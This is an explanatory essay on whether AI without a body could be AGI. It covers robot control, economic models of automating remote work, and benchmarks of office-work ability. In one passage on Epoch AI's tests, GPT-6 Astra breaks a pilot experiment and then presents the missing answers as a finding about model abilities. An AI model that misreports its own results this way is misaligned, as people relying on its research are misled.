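A machine that can add on an abacus but can't load a washing machine is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had time to make these skills very efficient. Picking up a sock feels easy because most of the processing it requires is unconscious. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we are not especially good at it.

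This explains why people find the sock easy, but a machine does not have to repeat evolution to learn the same skill. The other common explanation for why robots struggle is a lack of data. People have written trillions of words, including many worked solutions to mathematical problems, but there is no comparable record of how they move their hands when they sort laundry. Google's 130,000 demonstrations were a large dataset for a robot but a tiny one compared with the text that a language model learns from.

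If data is the main problem, collecting more of it should help, and so far it has. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. People had steered the robots through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he had expected some of them to require a sense of force. The two explanations can both be true, since evolution may have given children a head start that robots have to get from data.

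Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes the paradox as the idea that reasoning needs very little computation while perception and movement need a lot. This version is out of date, because advanced reasoning now takes more computing power than many movements do. Most robots run their control models on board, but Astra is far too large for that, as the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen told Williams.

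Robots can now do some physical tasks that are effortless for most people, such as walking across a room. Every model in Artificial Analysis's test could get the humanoid to its destination. The remaining failures are mostly in tasks with soft objects, awkward grips or precise contact. Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, is still a fair description of what robots do with their hands, but it describes robots in general less well than it did a few years ago.

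### Missing equipment or a missing skill?

Whether a model without a body could be an AGI depends partly on how it could learn to control one. If a body is just a device that any general model can learn to use, lacking one is like a human disability, and the model is no less intelligent for it than a paralysed physicist is for needing assistants. But if movement requires its own training on physical data, it is a separate ability, and a model that lacks it is less general than a typical adult.

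There are good arguments for the first view. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (Weijin Research, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which ran the July tests, regards robot control as a by-product of general ability that needs no special training. Playground's data partly supports this. Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81), which makes sense if a model controls a robot by writing code.

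However, the newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding score predicts on Playground's scale, where a lead of d points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by 10^(d/400). Its odds are therefore about nine times the predicted odds. General intelligence scores don't explain the difference either. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically on robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the recent progress is weaker evidence that general ability is enough to control a robot.

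A skill that needs some training is not necessarily separate from general intelligence. People have to practise before they can drive a digger, but that doesn't mean they lacked general intelligence beforehand. The test is how much a model's general ability reduces the practice it needs. Five attempts and a page of notes were enough for Astra to play the piano reliably, but not for any model to load the laundry.

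Roboticists disagree about how much of robot control language models could take over. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, told Greengard in *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. That strong claim is hard to reconcile with language models now leading a robot-control ranking. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Shen doubts this, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and a robot needs a local model in case its connection fails. Weijin Research reports that most people at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to divide the work.

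The results favour the disability view for navigating, choosing objects and placing them slowly. For dexterous handling, they favour the view that movement is a separate ability, though general models may be able to learn it quickly. The comparison with the physicist is therefore limited, because her assistants already have skilled hands, as she did before her accident, while a model controlling a robot's hands still has to learn to use them.

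This distinction matters only for definitions of AGI that include physical tasks. Under the stricter Metaculus question, for example, a model that had never learned to handle small parts would not qualify even with access to robot arms.

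## How much would the economy grow if all computer-based work were automated?

Suppose models could do all remote work as well as people do, which they can't yet, while physical work stayed as it is today. Estimates of what the economy would then produce range from about 50% more to about 300 times as much. People disagree somewhat about how much of today's work is remote, but far more about what happens when remote work becomes almost free and physical work does not.

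### How much work is remote?

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many Americans could work from home during the pandemic. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation, which also contains surveys of working conditions. Signs that a job could not be done at home included working outdoors every day, using email less than once a month, and dealing with violent people at least once a week. The jobs they classified as possible to do at home made up 37% of US jobs and paid 46% of all wages.

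In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett looked at individual tasks instead. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and he checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled 34% of the tasks remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%.

Barnett suggests that Dingel and Neiman found so many more remote jobs because the two counts had different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted remote services that they would not normally have considered good enough, such as seeing a doctor by video. Dingel and Neiman also looked for conditions that would rule out working from home, so a job could count as remote even if some of its tasks were better done in person. They also counted jobs, while Barnett counted occupations, so an occupation with a few thousand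 workers matters as much in Barnett's count as one with millions.

Barnett's two figures, 34% of tasks and 13% of occupations, differ because most jobs mix remote and on-site tasks. If remote tasks were distributed at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five remote tasks out of five (0.34⁵ ≈ 0.0045). The actual share is 13%, so remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. Even so, most remote tasks are probably in jobs that also require someone on site, where a model could do part of the work but not replace the worker.

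*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a much broader count, with 62.4% of American workers in "cognitive occupations", meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. This category includes nurses and schoolteachers, who do much of their work on site.

The choice of count affects whether a model that can only use a computer would meet the standard of "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. If "most" means more than half, a model that did all remote work and nothing else would fall short by all of these measures, narrowly on Dingel and Neiman's figure of 46% of wages and by more on Barnett's. Wages are probably the fairest measure, since the standard concerns value. Cognitive occupations easily exceed half, but a model without a body could not do all of the work in them.

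### The elasticity of substitution

If automation makes remote work cheap, its share of the economy could shrink or grow. Barnett compares farming and textiles. Machines made farming vastly more productive, but it is now only 1–2% of US GDP because people who have enough to eat spend their extra money on other things. Textiles, by contrast, became a larger part of the British economy when factories mechanised spinning and weaving during the Industrial Revolution.

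The pattern remote work would follow depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about σ% more of it for each unit of physical work. When σ is below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so spending on remote work falls and the scarce input, physical work, limits output. When σ is above 1, spending on remote work rises.

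Barnett puts this into a standard formula called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the economy's output, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of non-remote work, all measured relative to today so that each starts at 1. The parameter α is remote work's initial share, which Barnett sets at 0.34.

He imagines that data centres run tens of billions of digital workers, which would multiply remote labor by between 100 and 1,000. Take σ = 0.5 first. Then ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

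Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

With ten times as much remote labor, output is 1/(0.034 + 0.66) = 1.44, or 44% higher than today. With 1,000 times as much, it is 1/(0.00034 + 0.66) = 1.51. The further hundredfold increase adds little because the first term in the denominator was already close to zero. Even with infinite remote labor, output can't rise above 1/0.66, or 1.52.

A building firm with free architects, planners and accountants would face the same sort of limit. It could build more houses than before, because better plans would waste less of the bricklayers' time. But once the plans were as good as they could be, adding more architects would not help the firm build any more houses.

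At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = R^0.34 × N^0.66. Multiplying remote labor by 1,000 raises output about tenfold, since 1,000^0.34 ≈ 10.5, and output can keep growing without limit as remote labor increases. At σ = 10, ρ is 0.9 and 1,000^0.9 is about 501, so the same increase in remote labor raises output to (0.34 × 501 + 0.66)^(1/0.9), or about 303 times today's level.

These calculations leave out the people who used to do the remote work. Of every 100 workers, 34 would lose their jobs to software. If half of them moved to physical work, there would be 83 physical workers instead of 66, so N would rise to 1.26. At σ = 0.5, output would then be 1.9 times today's instead of 1.5. Barnett says the economy could double in this case even on pessimistic assumptions. *GATE* (2025), a larger economic model from the same research group, covers only the extremes, where displaced workers either all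 move to the remaining tasks or all stop working. In the simple formula, output would be 2.3 times today's if they all moved.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the remote labor | The same, if half the displaced workers move to physical jobs | Limit with infinite remote labor and no one moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
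| 1 | 10 | 12 | None |
| 4 | 240 | 240 | None |
| 10 | 300 | 300 | None |

The limit on growth can be high. At σ = 0.9, the economy could in theory grow 42-fold, but with 1,000 times as much remote labor it would grow only to about six times its present size.

The share of work that is remote matters too, but less. These are the limits at an elasticity of 0.5, if no displaced workers move:

| What is counted as automated | Share | Limit on output |
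|---|---|---|
| Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote | 13% | 1.15 |
| Remote tasks | 34% | 1.52 |
| Jobs that can be done at home | 37% | 1.59 |
| Wages of jobs that can be done at home | 46% | 1.85 |
| Jobs in cognitive occupations | 62.4% | 2.66 |

The wage figure is arguably the best, because α is meant to be remote work's share of income and remote jobs pay better than average. Barnett's 34% in effect treats every task as equally valuable, so his estimates are probably too low. But raising α from 34% to 46% increases the limit by only about a fifth, whereas raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 increases output about sevenfold.

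The elasticity also complicates OpenAI's definition of AGI. At σ = 0.5, 1,000 times the remote labor would reduce remote work's share of income from 34% to about 0.05%. Software would be doing all the remote work, but that work would hardly count as economically valuable any more. At σ = 10, the share would rise to more than 99%. Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition could therefore depend on whether work is valued at prices from before or after automation.

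### Is remote work a good substitute for physical work?

Barnett considers a high elasticity more likely. He thinks a tenfold expansion of the US economy is probable and a hundredfold one is "not out of the question". If the tenfold expansion took a decade, growth would average about 26% a year.

His main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working remotely in 2020, but GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that if output depended heavily on in-person work, it would have collapsed. Much of the fall may have come from the millions who stopped working altogether. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against taking the exact number seriously.

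But the pandemic showed that many people could do their existing jobs from home, not that more remote work could make up for less physical work. Hospitals, farms and warehouses kept their staff on site and didn't try to replace them with remote workers. The jobs that moved online were the easiest to move, so we can learn little from them about the jobs that stayed. Government spending also propped up the economy at the time. Barnett himself adds that GDP may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

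He also considers that the pandemic may have gone smoothly because much work could already be done remotely, rather than because the elasticity is high. He thinks this makes little difference, since digital workers could then take over a larger share of the economy. But it greatly changes the size of the effect. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no one changing jobs, a tenfold expansion is possible only if 90% of all work is remote, and no estimate comes close to that.

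Barnett's other evidence is about skilled and unskilled workers, whom he uses as stand-ins for remote and non-remote ones. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between these groups at 1 to 3, and that the true value might be about 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish lower estimates. This is more useful than the pandemic evidence because it concerns one kind of worker replacing another. But the groups don't match very well. Surgeons and dentists are highly skilled and work on site, while many call-centre workers without degrees could work from anywhere. The estimates also come from changes in the supply of graduates that were much smaller than a 1,000-fold increase.

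For his pessimistic case, Barnett uses the elasticity between food and everything else, which studies often set at about 0.5. He reasons that remote and physical work must be easier to substitute for each other than food and refrigerators are for a starving person. But that value comes from research on inflation in developing countries, where economists needed a plausible number for their model and didn't estimate it carefully. Research on how businesses produce things often finds much lower values. For example, the economist Enghin Atalay estimated in 2017 that American industries can hardly replace one purchased input with another. An elasticity of 0.25 would limit the gain from automating remote work to 15%, unless displaced workers moved to other jobs.

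### Accountants and bricklayers

Even a correct estimate of today's elasticity might not help much, because the elasticity can change as remote labor becomes more plentiful. For example, a hypothetical economy might have only two industries: accounting, which supplies 34% of output, and bricklaying, which supplies the rest. Accounting firms spend three-quarters of their money on remote work and a quarter on physical work, such as looking after the office. Bricklaying firms do the reverse. Within each firm, one kind of work can hardly replace the other, but customers switch very easily between the two industries' products.

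At first, this economy has an overall elasticity of about 10. When remote work gets cheaper, so does accounting, and customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying. An economist studying the economy at this stage might predict a 300-fold expansion.

Instead, physical workers leave bricklaying to look after a growing number of accounting offices, until no bricklayers are left to hire. Of every 100 units of work at the start, 0.34 × 25 + 0.66 × 75 = 58 are physical. Each unit of accounting needs a quarter of a unit of physical work, so those 58 units can support at most 58/0.25 = 232 units of accounting. Output stalls at about 2.3 times its original level, and the elasticity has fallen below 1.

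The example is unrealistic, since nobody would want an economy that produced only accounts, and it doesn't show that the real economy would stall at 2.3. The result depends heavily on how much physical work the most digital industry needs. If accounting firms needed only 1% physical work instead of 25%, the same economy could grow about 50-fold. But the example does show that evidence from small changes, such as the shift to home working in 2020, can't establish what would happen after a 1,000-fold change. It also suggests that the overall elasticity is less useful to measure than the amount of physical work remaining in the industries people would spend more on if remote work were nearly free. For example, a hospital needs much more physical work than a video game, which needs very little apart from the data centre and its electricity.

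### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their account of economic growth on limits like these. They divide production into many tasks and assume an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, which makes every task essential. If output of every task except one were infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task, which they call a "weak link".

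In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti explain why they think the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 or lower. Economists who measure how easily firms replace workers with machines typically find an elasticity of about 0.5. That estimate reflects firms' ability to reassign whole tasks to machines. If firms couldn't reassign tasks between workers and machines, replacement would be harder, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

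The draft also reports that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of the economy's income should be growing. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that spending on it shrank as a share of the economy even as its use grew enormously, much as happened with food.

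This is a better precedent than the pandemic because computing did become vastly more plentiful over several decades, but it is still imperfect. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people must decide which matrix to invert. A model that could do all remote work would make that decision too, which would remove a weak link that held back earlier computers, but the physical weak links would remain. The share also comes from data published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

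*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, uses the example of infinite software. Software is about 2% of GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make the economy only about 2% richer. This is the same calculation as before, with a share of 0.02 in place of 0.34 (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). Remote work is a far larger share than software, and at the same elasticity an infinite amount of it would make the economy 52% richer. Weak links would limit this to a large one-off gain rather than explosive growth, but the gain is still big enough that the software example doesn't show AI can't matter much to the economy, as people sometimes take it to.

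Growth can continue after that only if machines take over more tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, most past growth happened this way. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy benefits whenever a task moves from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its subsequent growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labor and capital). They relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated and when, a step they call heroic, so the exact figure is uncertain.

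In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Both forecasts allow for machines eventually doing physical tasks too. If automation stopped after remote work, the economy would resemble the one in which automation froze in 1950, because machines would keep improving at tasks that mattered less and less.

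Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones's growth scenarios are much too cautious. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because it predicts earlier automation. It also criticizes Jones and Tonetti for assuming a fixed set of tasks. If people invent new products that need very little physical work, the economy could grow without machines first improving its weak links, the tasks that limit output.

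Jones and Tonetti discuss new tasks, but treat most inventions as new ways of doing old ones. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. This view works well for food and housing, which people need however rich they become. It is less convincing for entertainment or companionship, where something entirely new might replace the old activity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers are divided largely because they disagree about how much such bottlenecks limit growth. Better data on past growth can't fully settle that disagreement, because the new products don't exist yet.

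### What could happen by 2030?

These calculations describe an economy after the automation has happened. They don't cover how long it takes or who loses their job. Korinek and colleagues, in work published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, model the next few years instead. Jones is a coauthor, but they take their elasticity between tasks, 0.5, from earlier research by other economists and note that Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

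Their model has two groups of workers, those in cognitive occupations and everyone else, and AI affects only the cognitive group. AI takes over work one piece at a time. For instance, a law firm might use it to review some contracts but not others. On each piece of work, AI either helps a person or does the job alone. For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × how often it is used for them × gain each time

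In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can affect 30% of tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40% of that work. Where they use it, productivity rises by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57%. Labor earns 60% of income, so overall productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, mainly because AI makes investment more profitable and the economy builds more data centres, machines and other capital.

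The "modest" and "extreme" scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The wage and GDP figures below are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
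| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of all income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Wages for physical and computer-based work diverge because physical work becomes the scarce input. When AI makes the economy richer, people want more houses, repairs and care, but AI does no physical work in this model. Employers therefore compete for electricians and carers, and their wages rise. Former office workers could fill some of these jobs, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician, so many former office workers are unemployed while they look for other work.

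In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Physical workers' gains roughly cancel out cognitive workers' losses, and the entire increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their losses would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

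In every reported version of the extreme scenario, GDP rises substantially and physical workers' wages rise relative to those of cognitive workers. Other results depend more on the assumptions. If the economy could add capital only slowly, GDP would be 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage would fall by 9% instead of rising by 10%. If capital were available without limit at the usual return, GDP would be 43% higher. The effect on office workers depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If wages adjusted immediately, almost everyone would keep a job, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower.

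The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. This omission makes the model a fairly good description of what AI without a body might do. But even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, which is some way short of everything people do on computers. In the model, AI also speeds up research, but this adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030.

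They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Putting the answers into the model gives a median increase in GDP of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The public has no special knowledge of this, and the answers varied widely. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and its use are growing. In the model, the scenarios hardly differ before 2027, so we can't yet tell from today's figures for growth and unemployment which one we are in.

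### If machines could do the physical work too

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the opposite case, in which computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines, and computing power grows without limit. This case makes it clearer what a body would be worth.

He divides work into two types. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, providing shelter, delivering goods, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is "accessory" if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price soaring. Possible examples are crafts, live performance and fine dining.

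Restrepo proves that in such an economy computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though they may leave some accessory work to people. People can still do bottleneck work alongside the computers, but the economy no longer depends on them. Once this happens, output is

Y = A × (computing power + human work, measured in the computing power needed to replace it)

where A is the value of one unit of computing power. Human work has become just another source of something that computers also supply. Output therefore grows as fast as computing power does, even if the number of workers never changes.

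The formula also puts a ceiling on wages. Suppose the computing power and energy needed to do an electrician's job cost $20 an hour. Nobody would pay a human electrician more than that, however rich the economy became. Wages stop growing while output continues to rise, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because people could keep working with each other as if AI did not exist. He notes that this argument can fail if people and AI compete for something limited, such as land.

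AI without a body could not do most of the bottleneck work on his list. Food, shelter, energy and deliveries require someone or something to move physical objects. Even if computing power grew without limit, the economy would still need people for these jobs, and nothing would cap their pay. Under the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,000 times the remote labor, physical workers would earn about 2.3 times as much as today and receive nearly all of the economy's labor income.

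It also shows how valuable robots would be at that point. Once remote work is nearly free, total output is almost exactly proportional to the amount of physical work. Adding enough robots to double the physical workforce would therefore nearly double the economy, while doubling the number of remote workers again would add almost nothing.

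## If models reason so well, why do they not yet do most computer-based jobs?

The growth estimates assume models that can do all remote work as well as people, which today's models can't. Remote work requires no body, and the best models are excellent at mathematics. If reasoning were the only obstacle, they should already be running payrolls and managing projects by themselves.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model in September 2026, gives scores that show the contrast:

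| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | Not given | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. Agents' Last Exam is a set of professional tasks from many industries. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% on what appears to be the same exam. OpenAI reports nearly 50% for Claude Fable 5, which was available by then, so the two figures may be based on different definitions of success.

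AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work. It places a model in a simulated office with customer records, email threads and calendars. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the tasks use 47 software tools and cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR. A program compares the final state of the office's systems with fixed criteria, so a model that sends an invoice to the wrong customer fails the task even if its reasoning was sensible.

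This kind of marking is harsh on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 45-step workflow only about 40% of the time (0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40). So a model can score 41% without misunderstanding most office work. OpenAI also lists no human scores for comparison, and a busy sales assistant might not get 100% either.

The gap is also closing quickly. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. OpenAI says it combined better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", so better reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, completed 69.6% of nine-hour simulated workdays in a different test. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13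 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

### Could a model work at Epoch AI?

Epoch AI, the research group that published Barnett's estimates, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one unaided attempt at each task.

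Staff marked the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

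In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models still met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Some of the failures were basic. In October, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher with far less mathematical skill would probably have wondered whether the setup was broken. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their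 first attempts, and struggled to pick out what mattered in their results.

No model passed a single task, partly because Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them. For example, when Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, Epoch dropped that task and began to automate it in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes models look further from automating the job than they are. Eleven tasks at one research group also can't represent office work in general.

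### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long skilled professionals take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

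In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Half the time is not good enough for most employers, so METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Both numbers come from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

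p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's figures for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.8, and the same curve would give a 95% horizon of about 4 minutes. That last number is rough, because measuring very high reliability would require many more short tasks than METR has.

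The fall was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, a 14-fold difference. But some of this difference comes from the choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable curves could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, the difference for Opus 4.6 would be between four- and fivefold. If the newest models' 50% horizons are also between 4.5 and 14 times as long as their 80% horizons, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% would correspond to one of between two and six hours at 80%.

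Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

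METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because the tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, and have success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the times were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less. When METR judged a model's work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also disputes the common reading of METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers.

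The November update therefore included work that is harder to score. Models are improving at this work too, but from a lower level. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires plenty of reasoning but has no answer key.

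### Why did GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree?

Two studies in 2025 tested models on ordinary paid work and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI's GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, found that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, found that the best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects.

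Both used human judges to compare the AI's work with a professional's, and both counted a tie as a success in the figures below. They differed mainly in the choice of tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Where they came from | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers had already done them for clients |
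| Typical work | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Video, product art, web design and other visual work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose occupations in which people do much of the work digitally. A typical task is preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and a standard the model has to look up. The answer is a document, which is what language models are best at producing.

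The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that judges can assess by looking or listening, which favours multimedia work. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Such work can be done without a body, but it requires sight or hearing and many small adjustments, so a text-only model could do very little of it, however well it reasoned.

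Limited software and time also held the models back, but these limits explain only some of the gap. In the first round, the models had a one-hour limit and little suitable software. One setup couldn't run Photoshop because it used Linux, and another relied on a separate video generator that garbled text. The organisers later installed more programs and extended the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each scored only about 4%.

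Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model all the instructions at the start and never let it discuss them with the client. GDPval's 74% and the Remote Labor Index's 4% are therefore not estimates of how much office or remote work models could do. High scores on either test would suggest that workers could delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but not that models could replace them.

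A third choice of tasks gives another answer. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to sample work by its share of GDP, because much of that work is not worth the price of a leading model. Their 206 tasks come from fields where better answers are worth the most, such as chip design, law and finance. This is sensible for someone deciding which model to buy, but less useful for estimating how much of the economy a model could automate, since it leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

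### Which abilities are missing?

Some heavy users of the models think little is missing, at least in software. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task they could think of and concluded that it belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The business professor Ethan Mollick is more cautious. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He finds the remaining weaknesses hard to describe, because simple errors no longer account for them.

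Critics usually say models lack reliability, judgment about vague goals, unwritten knowledge, memory that lasts for weeks, and the ability to learn on the job. Better reasoning would help with some of these more than others.

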